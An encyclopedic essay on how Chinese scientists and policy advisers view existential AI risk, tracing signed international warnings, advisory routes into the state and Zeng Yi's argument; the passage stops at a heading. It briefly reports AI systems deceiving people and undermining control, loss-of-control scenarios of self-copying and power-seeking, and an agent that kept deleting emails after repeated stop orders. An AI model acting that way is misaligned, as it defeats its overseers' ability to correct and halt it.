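# Chinese academics on existential risk from AI, and their place in China's AI governance

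## What existential risk means and how Chinese academics advise the state

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Some of China's best-known computer scientists and governance scholars have signed international warnings about it, including the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023. Other Chinese scholars think such warnings are mistaken, or treat extreme risks as one part of the larger task of making AI serve human and sustainable development. Several of these scholars also advise the Chinese government. The government has its own priorities and vocabulary, so a similarity between its wording and a scholar's does not by itself show that the scholar influenced the government.

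### The vocabulary of risk

Extinction risk, the narrowest of the terms in use, is the risk that humanity dies out, for example because someone uses AI to design a virus that nobody survives. Existential risk also includes futures in which people live on but permanently lose any say over what happens to them. A takeover by AI systems that humans could never remove would count even if nobody died.

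Catastrophic risk has a far lower threshold than existential risk. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, define a catastrophe as an exceptionally destructive event with lasting effects on many people over a wide area. They set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It would be a catastrophe, for example, if a group followed a chatbot's instructions to make a nerve agent and killed hundreds of people with it in several cities.

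The difference matters when reading Chinese documents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That seems fair, but the listing is not evidence that they are considering extinction, since planning for earthquakes does not assume that one could cause human extinction.

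Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that evades its creators, acquires resources, copies itself and amasses power. But the phrase also covers a software agent that ignores an instruction to stop and wipes a company's files, which an engineer may be able to repair the same day. Loss of control is the usual term in Chinese official documents, and it suits the outlook of Chinese policymakers, who, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reported in September 2026, have generally treated AI as powerful but governable, while the American debate has centred on whether it threatens humanity's existence. Brian Tse, founder of the AI safety group Concordia AI, told the outlet that experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks and differ over framing and priority. His organisation works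 to connect the two communities, which makes him well informed but also gives him some reason to see agreement.

### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, explain that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm).

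The national standard for chatbots and other generative AI services has an English title chosen by its Chinese authors, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's translators preferred "safety" to "security". English readers expect "security" rules to deal with hackers, spies and threats to the state, and "safety" rules to stop a product from hurting people by accident. "Safety" may also make them think of everything that AI researchers have come to mean by the word, up to loss of control.

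The standard fits both readings. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), it covers 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A related draft on training data, which CSET published in English as *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, defines *anquan* as ranging from people's physical safety to the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

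Alex Colville, who wrote the China Media Project piece, cited the chatbot standard to argue against a view then becoming more common abroad, that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. He named Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, among those who held it. Colville's evidence is strong for public chatbots, which the standard regulates. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide he wrote after the US-China summit of May 2026, Sheehan largely agrees about the past, writing that China's internet regulator spent most of its effort on what it calls content security. He adds that in about the last two years the regulator and its subordinate bodies have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of human control. *Anquan* now covers both the older and the newer concerns, so readers of an official text have to check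 which risks it mentions alongside the word before deciding what the text is evidence of.

The word also appears in an official formula, that development and *anquan* deserve equal emphasis, which is in China's 2023 rules on generative AI. The draft of April 2023 would have required training data and chatbot output to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. The final version, in July, added the call for equal emphasis but was much less restrictive, so in this case equal emphasis meant more weight on development than before. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, connect both changes to the Party's wish to stimulate growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

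Official voices deny that the two aims conflict. "High-level security does not constrain innovation—it safeguards innovation," said Lu Wei of the Cyber Security Association of China, an industry group under the internet regulator, in a remark published in Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* in August 2026. This claim is hard to refute, but it offers little guidance when the aims do conflict, for example over whether to hold back a powerful model for more tests. For scholars, the formula probably matters most as a guide to how to present their proposals. Those who want restrictions do better to call them a condition of lasting development than a reason to stop, and those who want speed still need to mention safety.

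### Who makes AI policy

The Communist Party holds the real power over AI policy, whichever body signs a document. According to Sheehan, state bodies report to Party commissions and also have Party committees inside them. Two important commissions sit below Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo Standing Committee. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, chairs the one for cyberspace, and Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, chairs the Central Science and Technology Commission. The latter took its present form in 2023, and IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, describes it as part of the Party's tightening control over science.

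Below them the work divides roughly as follows, on Sheehan's account.

| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| State Council (the cabinet) | Issues the big development plans, such as the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 "AI Plus" programme |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces the binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots; serves as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission |
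| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy and, since the arrival of ChatGPT, coordinates AI policy across ministries by a mechanism that remains unclear to outsiders |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the leadership on the direction of science and funds major projects; serves as the office of the Party's science commission |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Leads on industrial uses and does much of the technical work on standards and testing |

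Scholars help shape how the leaders' broad wishes become regulations. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: events that create a problem, the ideology of Xi and the Party that defines it, a "world of ideas" in which academics, journalists and companies debate remedies, and the bureaucracy that writes the rule. Proposals move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the direction, and no decision goes against his stated wishes, but Sheehan found no sign that Xi had dictated the early AI rules, and often traced provisions to academics or think tanks.

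The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms are an example. The Party originally worried about control over news feeds. Academics and journalists had documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the regulators added protections for those workers.

### Routes from the university to the state

Singer and colleagues describe academics as main conduits for policy ideas in China. Six advisers matter most in the argument over existential risk, four of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing:

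- Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.
- Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and, as Bit Wise (2024), in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, notes, is a counsellor to the State Council.
- Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by scientists from many countries.
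- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy.
- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics, and directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.
- Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down Frontier AI Development*.

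Expert committees are the most visible route. The science ministry has one on AI governance, chaired by Xue, which published principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. In the norms, the committee called for humans to keep control over AI. A member can get a sentence into a text that carries some official weight, and such sentences last. Sheehan sees their influence in the wording of China's later diplomatic proposals. But the texts are not binding, and because the whole committee issues them, they are a poor place for one member's alarming minority opinion. A committee's influence also depends on its ministry, and the science ministry has had a smaller role in domestic AI rules since a reorganisation in 2023.

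Officials choose the question when they commission a report. When face-swapping videos caught the Chinese public's attention in the late 2010s, regulators asked policy analysts and technical organisations close to government to explore possible rules, according to Carnegie Endowment (2024). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities...* (2026) points out that the Foreign Ministry depends heavily on outside experts, among them Xue's institute, because it cannot assess the risks of advanced models itself. Advisers can set out options, bring in foreign experience and steer officials away from bad ideas. They have little opportunity to raise questions that officials did not ask, such as whether anyone should build a certain kind of system at all.

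Scholars can choose their own question by publishing without a commission. Two teams, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one under the law professor Zhang Linghan, have drafted entire AI laws. Ng, a Concordia AI researcher, observed in the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China* that both drafts contain provisions relevant to the most advanced systems. Such drafts have no legal effect, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes, but they offer ready-made clauses to the people who will write the actual law.

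Drafting technical standards is duller work but may matter more, because the regulator checks chatbots against the standards before companies can launch them. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer contributed to the 2025 standards, according to China Media Project. Specialists have more influence on standards when they can turn a concern into a test, and risks that nobody yet knows how to measure are harder to include. In an example from Ng, the standards committee TC260 advised developers in February 2024 to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but gave no concrete tests for them. In May, the committee used that document to produce a first draft of a more authoritative national standard, which omitted the long-term risks. TC260 returned to them that September in a non-binding framework.

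A few scholars brief China's leaders in person, which is the most direct way for an academic to reach them. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president, spoke at the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. The leaders choose the theme as well as the speaker, however, and a speaker who hopes to be invited back has good reason to keep to that theme. Xi used the session to call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but this does not show that Zheng proposed them.

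University posts affect all the other routes for advising the state. Singer and colleagues explain that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national aims. A president can found an institute, hire people who work on AI risk and raise the subject with officials as a colleague. But the president also answers to the Party for the university, so open dissent would risk more than the president's own reputation.

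Advisers can speak more freely on some subjects than on others. In 2023 Sheehan found the debate over AI rules unusually lively and open for China, perhaps because the questions were technical and new and ministries had no established interests to defend, though few participants would argue against Party ideology. Advisers may also have access without authority. Asia Society counts Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng among the people who could connect the Chinese and American systems, but adds that none of them has formal power to negotiate. Sheehan says more generally that the people best placed to talk to Americans often hold little real power at home. Foreign readers may overestimate these scholars' influence because they are the Chinese scholars those readers are most likely to have heard of.

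### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of what these scholars think comes from their signed statements, speeches, articles arguing a case at length, and surveys. The records of advisory bodies show who had the chance to be heard. Official documents show what the state adopted, but give only indirect evidence of whose idea it was.

Nearly all of this is public speech under political constraint, and much of it has a foreign audience, so it is an imperfect guide to what scholars believe. A scholar at an international meeting may stress extreme risks because the hosts care about them and because the subject helps China join the discussion. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, probably mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Before a domestic audience, the same scholar may soften the point to fit the formula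 on development. Views that someone repeats in both settings deserve more trust. Yao, for example, has warned both at a conference in Shanghai and in joint statements with Western scientists that AI could eliminate humanity. Silence is harder to interpret, because a scholar who never mentions extinction may find the idea absurd or may have judged it unwise to raise.

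## Signed warnings and speeches by Chinese scientists

Since March 2023, Chinese scientists have signed at least nine international documents on extreme AI risk. The shortest is a single sentence about extinction, and the longest is several pages about hackers and pathogens. Some signatories asked for a halt to certain kinds of research and others only for better tests before release, so it matters which warning a person signed.

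### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The first of these documents was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked AI developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Zeng Yi signed it, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence. Huang Tiejun also signed, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based mostly on Chinese-language material. Huang is a computer scientist at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that built some of China's first large language models.

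Scientists in Beijing gave up fairly little by signing the letter. No Chinese company had a model as good as GPT-4 at the time, so a pause would have held up the leading American companies and given Chinese developers six months to catch up. That need not have been either man's motive. Huang at least took the letter seriously enough to claim in mid-2025 that it was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram calls this implausible, since OpenAI had launched several other major models in the meantime.

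The Statement on AI Risk followed in May 2023. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. They asked for nothing more specific. The organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a very short text might make it easier (Center for AI Safety, *Statement on AI Risk*, 2023).

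TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted three Chinese experts among the first 370 or so signatories: Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The list as it stood on 31 May 2023 includes those three and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. The Center for AI Safety later added Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, along with researchers at the Chinese companies SenseTime and ByteDance, and the original three are still listed. TechNode's count, less than one per cent of the signatories, probably reflects whom an American organisation could reach quickly more than it reflects opinion in China, particularly as Yao and Xue Lan, who were not among the three, signed stronger or more detailed texts soon afterwards.

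### Joint statements from the dialogues, 2023 to 2025

In October 2023 Chinese and Western scientists began writing their own statements together. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened a meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. It became the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the non-profit Safe AI Forum now organises. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* cites as a precedent the Cold War conference of scientists that won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 for its part in arms control.

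The Ditchley statement came out on 31 October, the eve of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, and people often confuse the two events. Noema's article even puts the dialogue at Bletchley. The full text is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). "We believe AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades," the signatories wrote, after describing terrorists who use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and future systems that escape human control altogether. They made unusually concrete requests:

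- Governments should require developers to register any model above a certain level of capability, open-source copies included, and to submit the most advanced ones to independent audits.
- Governments should define red lines, meaning limits that no AI system may cross, require the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses one, together with all its copies, and work together to preserve the ability to do so.
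- Leading developers should spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. (Press reports gave the figure as 30 per cent.)

Four people from Chinese institutions signed: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, and Zhang HongJiang, then chairman of BAAI. They also issued the statement in Chinese, in slightly stronger terms. AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version, but "will" (将) in the Chinese. The English version says developers "should" satisfy regulators that a system will not cross the red lines, while the Chinese says they "must" prove it to get the regulators' approval. These differences may be accidents of translation, but nobody toned the text down for Chinese readers.

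At the second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" (quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*). They proposed prohibiting the development of AI that can copy or improve itself without human involvement, seek power, deceive its creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese contingent grew from four to thirteen. The new members included Xue, Fu Ying, Huang and people from industry, among them Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance.

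On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. This is the organisers' own account. It does not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm committed them to nothing. Still, it shows that the signatories presented Chinese officials in Beijing with a statement containing the word "existential".

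Two months later the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and 22 others. Four of the 25 worked in China: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and the political scientist Gao Qiqi. The group argued that unchecked AI development could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, and repeated the request for a third of research budgets. A co-author of a journal article is responsible for its reasoning as well as its conclusion, so these four names count for more here than on an open letter, though some of the 25 surely contributed little.

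At the third International Dialogue on AI Safety, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists asked governments to treat AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits every country regardless of who pays for it. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* names loss of human control and malicious use as dangers. It calls for international agreements on how to respond to an AI emergency, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and funding for research on how to verify what companies and states say about their AI systems. Twelve people from China signed, if Zhang Ya-Qin is included. One copy of the list omits him, but he took part in the meeting, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a directory on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory.

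At the Shanghai dialogue of July 2025, the signatories turned from future systems to present ones. They stated that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and gave examples of AI deceiving people. They called for mandatory safety evaluations before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Claims about how existing models behave in tests are easier to check than claims about the coming decades, which may have made cautious people more willing to sign. Fifteen of the signatories were from China, including a co-founder of the model developer StepFun and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body.

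### The superintelligence statement and what came after

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had earlier called for a six-month pause, made a much stronger demand. Its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* quotes the signatories' call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* lists the concerns behind the demand, which range from economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties to human extinction.

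Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Zeng has said that he and Xue Lan also signed. Zhang Peng, whose company now calls itself Z.ai, is a more surprising signatory. He is the only chief executive to have signed among the eight leading AI companies covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of their leaders did, and the institute found no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

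Signing was probably less of a sacrifice for Zhang Peng than it seems, even though his company tries to build the most capable models it can. A prohibition that applied to everyone would most hurt the companies closest to superintelligence, which in 2025 were American, and he could reasonably believe that no government was about to adopt one. His signature is good evidence that he was willing to be publicly associated with a call for prohibition, unlike the heads of the American companies, but weaker evidence of how he would act if such a rule were close.

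Later texts are milder or narrower. In late 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University launched AIR Net, a research network under an alliance of science organisations in countries of China's Belt and Road programme. Its members include several IDAIS signatories, and Xue is an adviser. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), which the two also issued, urges researchers to anticipate and report ethical risks and to work for "human and ecological flourishing", but does not mention extinction or red lines.

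The fifth dialogue, in London in April 2026, dealt mainly with people who use AI as a weapon. The signatories predicted that within a year groups with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Neither "existential" nor "extinction" appears in the English text, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces beneath the Chinese. Near the end, the signatories list loss of control among the later risks and say the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of them. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed.

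The London requests could still burden Chinese developers more than the earlier ones. The signatories want a binding legal arrangement that requires models with dangerous cyber capabilities to be tested before release and delayed if necessary. They consider this particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and developers cannot recall. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights.

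Less than two weeks after London, Xue and Zeng spoke about existential risk at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. Tsinghua University's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) presents this as a joint warning by four scholars, two Chinese and two from North American universities, who agreed that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome and that current assessments may underestimate it. The remarks that the university attributes to Xue personally are about China's flexible approach to regulation, "safe zones" where American and Chinese researchers could work together, and help for developing countries. Fear of catastrophe is much clearer in Zeng's own words, since MIRI's memo quotes him as saying at the same event that science has no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

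### Which names recur

The table covers people at Chinese institutions and companies, but not Chinese scientists who work abroad. It lists only prominent signatories of the open letters, because anyone could sign and tens of thousands did. It lists the whole Chinese contingent for the first four dialogues.

| Date | Document | Chinese signatories or authors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
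| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhan Xianyuan, Brian Tse; later Zhang Jianyi, Qin Hongwei, Zhang Hongyi |
| October 2023 | IDAIS, Oxford | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang |
| March 2024 | IDAIS, Beijing | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Zhang Peng, Li Hang, Tian Tian, Tian Suning |
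| May 2024 | *Science* paper | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Gao Qiqi |
| September 2024 | IDAIS, Venice | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin (lists differ), Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wang Zhongyuan, Yang Yaodong, Tang Jie, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao |
| July 2025 | IDAIS, Shanghai | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Gao Qiqi, Tian Tian, He Tianxing, Lu Chaochao, Brian Tse, Xu Wei, Zhu Yibo, Wei Kai, Fu Jie, Pan Xudong, Hu Naying |
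| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng; Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, by Zeng's account |
| April 2026 | IDAIS, London | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

Zhang Ya-Qin appears in eight of the nine rows, Yao in seven, Zeng in six and Xue in five. Fu Ying and Zhang HongJiang appear in three each. Of the 29 people in total, another nine appear twice and fourteen only once. Most of the regulars know one another well. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu are all at Tsinghua, and Huang, Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan have all led BAAI. The nine documents therefore show a small group that has kept its position for three years while bringing in younger researchers and some company staff, rather than nine independent samples of Chinese opinion.

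A missing signature is harder to interpret. Zeng did not sign in Shanghai in July 2025, but he says he signed the much more radical superintelligence statement three months later, so he probably had not changed his mind. He may have been elsewhere that week.

### What they tell Chinese audiences

Colleagues and officials at home can more easily cause trouble for a scientist who sounds alarmist than foreign hosts can, but Yao has raised existential risk with them anyway. He spoke about it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. In June 2025 he warned that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in MIRI's memo. A month later he signed the Shanghai statement on AI deception, which closely matches that warning.

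Huang has the longest record of writing on the subject in Chinese. In a 2015 article on a machine "superbrain", he concluded that nothing fundamental prevents machines from surpassing the human brain. He was hopeful about the result but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2021 he and six colleagues wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can. They traced the risks to models that people cannot interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to what they called the uncontrollability of consciousness. Logogram is sympathetic but finds the paper confused. The researchers recommend evolutionary algorithms for giving an AI human values, then call this extremely difficult in the next paragraph.

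In 2024 Huang predicted that within twenty years AI would be able to do anything a human can, far faster, and asked what would then be left for people to do. He distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the first atomic bomb, from slow ones, such as pollution by chemical fertilisers, and counts the flood of poor machine-written text as slow. He has also said that people should match their enthusiasm for development with equal effort to deal with the risks, though he doubted that this was realistic.

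Although Huang signed the pause letter, he doesn't sound like an advocate of pauses when he speaks Chinese. Asked in 2025 whether safety and progress conflict, he answered that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. Logogram notes, however, that BAAI has not produced much safety research. Huang also describes AGI as a future guardian of human civilisation that will carry it into space. He evidently takes extreme risk seriously as an idea but also wants AGI to arrive.

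Other senior scientists have given warnings in China without joining the international statements. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told the Wuzhen internet conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that nobody can reliably steer or explain neural networks, a much milder problem than an AI takeover. He also has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, an AI security company. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, came closer to the usual extinction argument. At the World AI Conference that summer, he warned that AI which repeatedly improves itself could slip out of human control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

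### Whether the warnings are for foreign consumption

Sceptics abroad sometimes suspect that Chinese scientists' warnings are a deception that the state encourages so that Western developers will slow down while China carries on. Another suspicion is that individual scientists say what their Western hosts like to hear because it brings invitations and prestige.

Chinese scientists' statements in Chinese count heavily against the theory that their warnings are meant to mislead foreigners. Most of the material in Logogram's essay comes from Chinese platforms, often from talks to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English, and its main effect has been to make Chinese readers worry about AI. The timing also counts against the theory, since Huang was writing about machines that surpass humans eight years before the first dialogue. The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese interest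 in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before Western governments were asking China to talk about it.

The signatories have repeated their message in China as well as abroad. They presented their statements to Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. Tsinghua published the full London text in Chinese on its website. In February 2026, Zeng discussed the call to prohibit superintelligence with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and concluded that it would be better to slow down a little than to risk an irreversible disaster. In the English excerpts in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he does not mention that he had signed the call.

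The suspicion that some Chinese experts comment on AI safety for prestige is harder to dismiss. Logogram considers it plausible that some want to join a worldwide class of farsighted technologists, and thinks this more likely the more recent and less substantial their contribution. This could well apply to some of the fourteen people who signed once, but it seems a poor explanation for Yao's involvement, since he already has the highest prize in his field.

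Foreign partners probably affect the wording. The most explicit language about extinction appears in texts that American non-profits drafted or that Western and Chinese scientists negotiated. When Zeng and his colleagues launched their network under a Belt and Road alliance, they wrote about flourishing and responsibility instead. Huang signed a pause letter in English but talks of spears and shields to Chinese interviewers. At least the central figures are sincerely concerned, but the statements may be starker than what some signatories would write alone.

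### What a signature can and cannot show

A signature is public, lasting and easy for an opponent to find, so signing carries some risk to a person's reputation. A professor who signs a call to prohibit superintelligence opposes a goal that some Chinese companies pursue openly. Still, the risk seems limited. Tsinghua published proud reports of the London declaration and the Capitol Hill meeting, the second with "existential AI risks" in its headline. Party officials head Chinese universities, so a university would be unlikely to advertise views that its superiors considered unacceptable. Warning of extinction therefore seems acceptable for a well-known scientist, at least when the proposed remedy is international cooperation.

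Someone could sign the extinction statement whether they put the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a hundred or one in two, because even a one per cent chance of losing everybody is reason enough for a global priority. The October 2023 claim that AI may pose an existential risk is also compatible with either estimate. Neither text shows that Yao or Zhang Ya-Qin expects disaster.

A signature also doesn't show agreement with every clause. The dialogue statements each contain a dozen or more recommendations, which the participants settled in two or three days, and people who sign such texts usually accept some lines for the sake of others. In the London statement, even the figures differ between languages. Near the end, the English text puts trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of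 millions of lives. It seems that few signatories compared the two versions line by line.

The lists reveal least about the views of people who did not sign. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped to host the 2025 dialogue. He attended but is not among the signatories. Zhou argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability, and his laboratory does some of the best work in China on testing models for dangerous abilities, according to Logogram's author. Someone relying on signatures alone would count Huang, whose laboratory does little safety research, among the worried and leave Zhou out.

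## Zeng Yi on extinction risk from present and future AI

Zeng Yi, who signed six of the nine documents, explained his fears about AI in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023). It appeared in the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, within a week of the Statement on AI Risk. Like most people who fear that AI could end humanity, Zeng worries about a future machine far more intelligent than its makers, but in 2023 he was more worried about machines that do not understand what they are doing.

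### The argument about present AI

His reasoning in the essay goes roughly as follows:

1. Present AI is a tool for processing information. It seems intelligent but understands nothing, so it does not know what a human being is or what it means to live or die.
2. It makes mistakes of kinds that people cannot predict.
3. If one of its operations endangered human survival, it would very likely fail to "realise" this.
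4. People might not notice in time either.
5. Networks connect so many things that the trouble could spread around the world.

Zeng concludes that AI could threaten human survival without reaching AGI or superintelligence. He adds that this could happen without any malfunction, if people misused AI, for example in autonomous weapons, or if AI exploited existing hostility and prejudice among them. He thought AI-written disinformation had already greatly damaged social trust.

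Zeng considers present AI more urgent than superintelligence mainly because there is less time to prepare for it. A superintelligence might see humans as ants and compete with them for resources, but it does not exist yet, and people may be able to deal with the problem if they start studying it now. Present systems are already in use, and their makers are racing one another while work on safety is "stretched thin". Zeng is arguing about what to work on first, and he doesn't claim that present AI is more likely to kill everyone. His priorities may have changed since. He says that in October 2025 he joined a call to prohibit superintelligence, so he presumably no longer regards it as a problem for later.

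In the essay, Zeng proposes the same remedies for both risks. He argues that developers must ensure that AI poses no existential risk, or at least minimize the risk. They should run extreme stress tests on their systems, and every country should have a seat on a Global AI Safety Committee. Zeng presents these measures as a way to keep AI development "steady and healthy". He describes the pause letter in the same terms, although it was a call for a halt.

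### From a mistake to extinction

An AI that makes unpredictable mistakes and understands nothing can do only as much harm as its connections to the world allow. A landmine understands death no better than a thermostat does, but it is dangerous because it contains explosives. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice could hurt one patient, or many if millions ask the same question. To cause extinction, a system would need access to something that can kill everybody, such as the means to make and spread a new pathogen, and people would have to fail to stop it. Zeng mentions autonomous weapons, but his five premises do not include this step.

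A malfunction is also unlikely to kill everyone. A superintelligence trying to do so could adapt when people fought back and search for survivors. A malfunction can do neither, and the first million deaths would give everyone else a strong reason to shut the system down. The essay therefore makes a good case that present AI poses a catastrophic risk, but a much weaker case that it poses an extinction risk.

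A small accident illustrates the gap. A researcher at Meta asked an AI agent to tidy an email inbox, and it began deleting all the messages. The researcher noticed in time and told it several times to stop, but it carried on. The mistake was unpredictable, and the agent apparently did not understand what it was destroying, much as Zeng describes. The damage was limited to emails because the agent had access to nothing else.

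The essay's argument rests mostly on unpredictable errors and hardly depends on the disputed question of whether AI "really" understands anything. Such errors would remain a problem in a machine that understood a good deal, just as doctors know what death is and still make fatal mistakes.

### Who holds the decision

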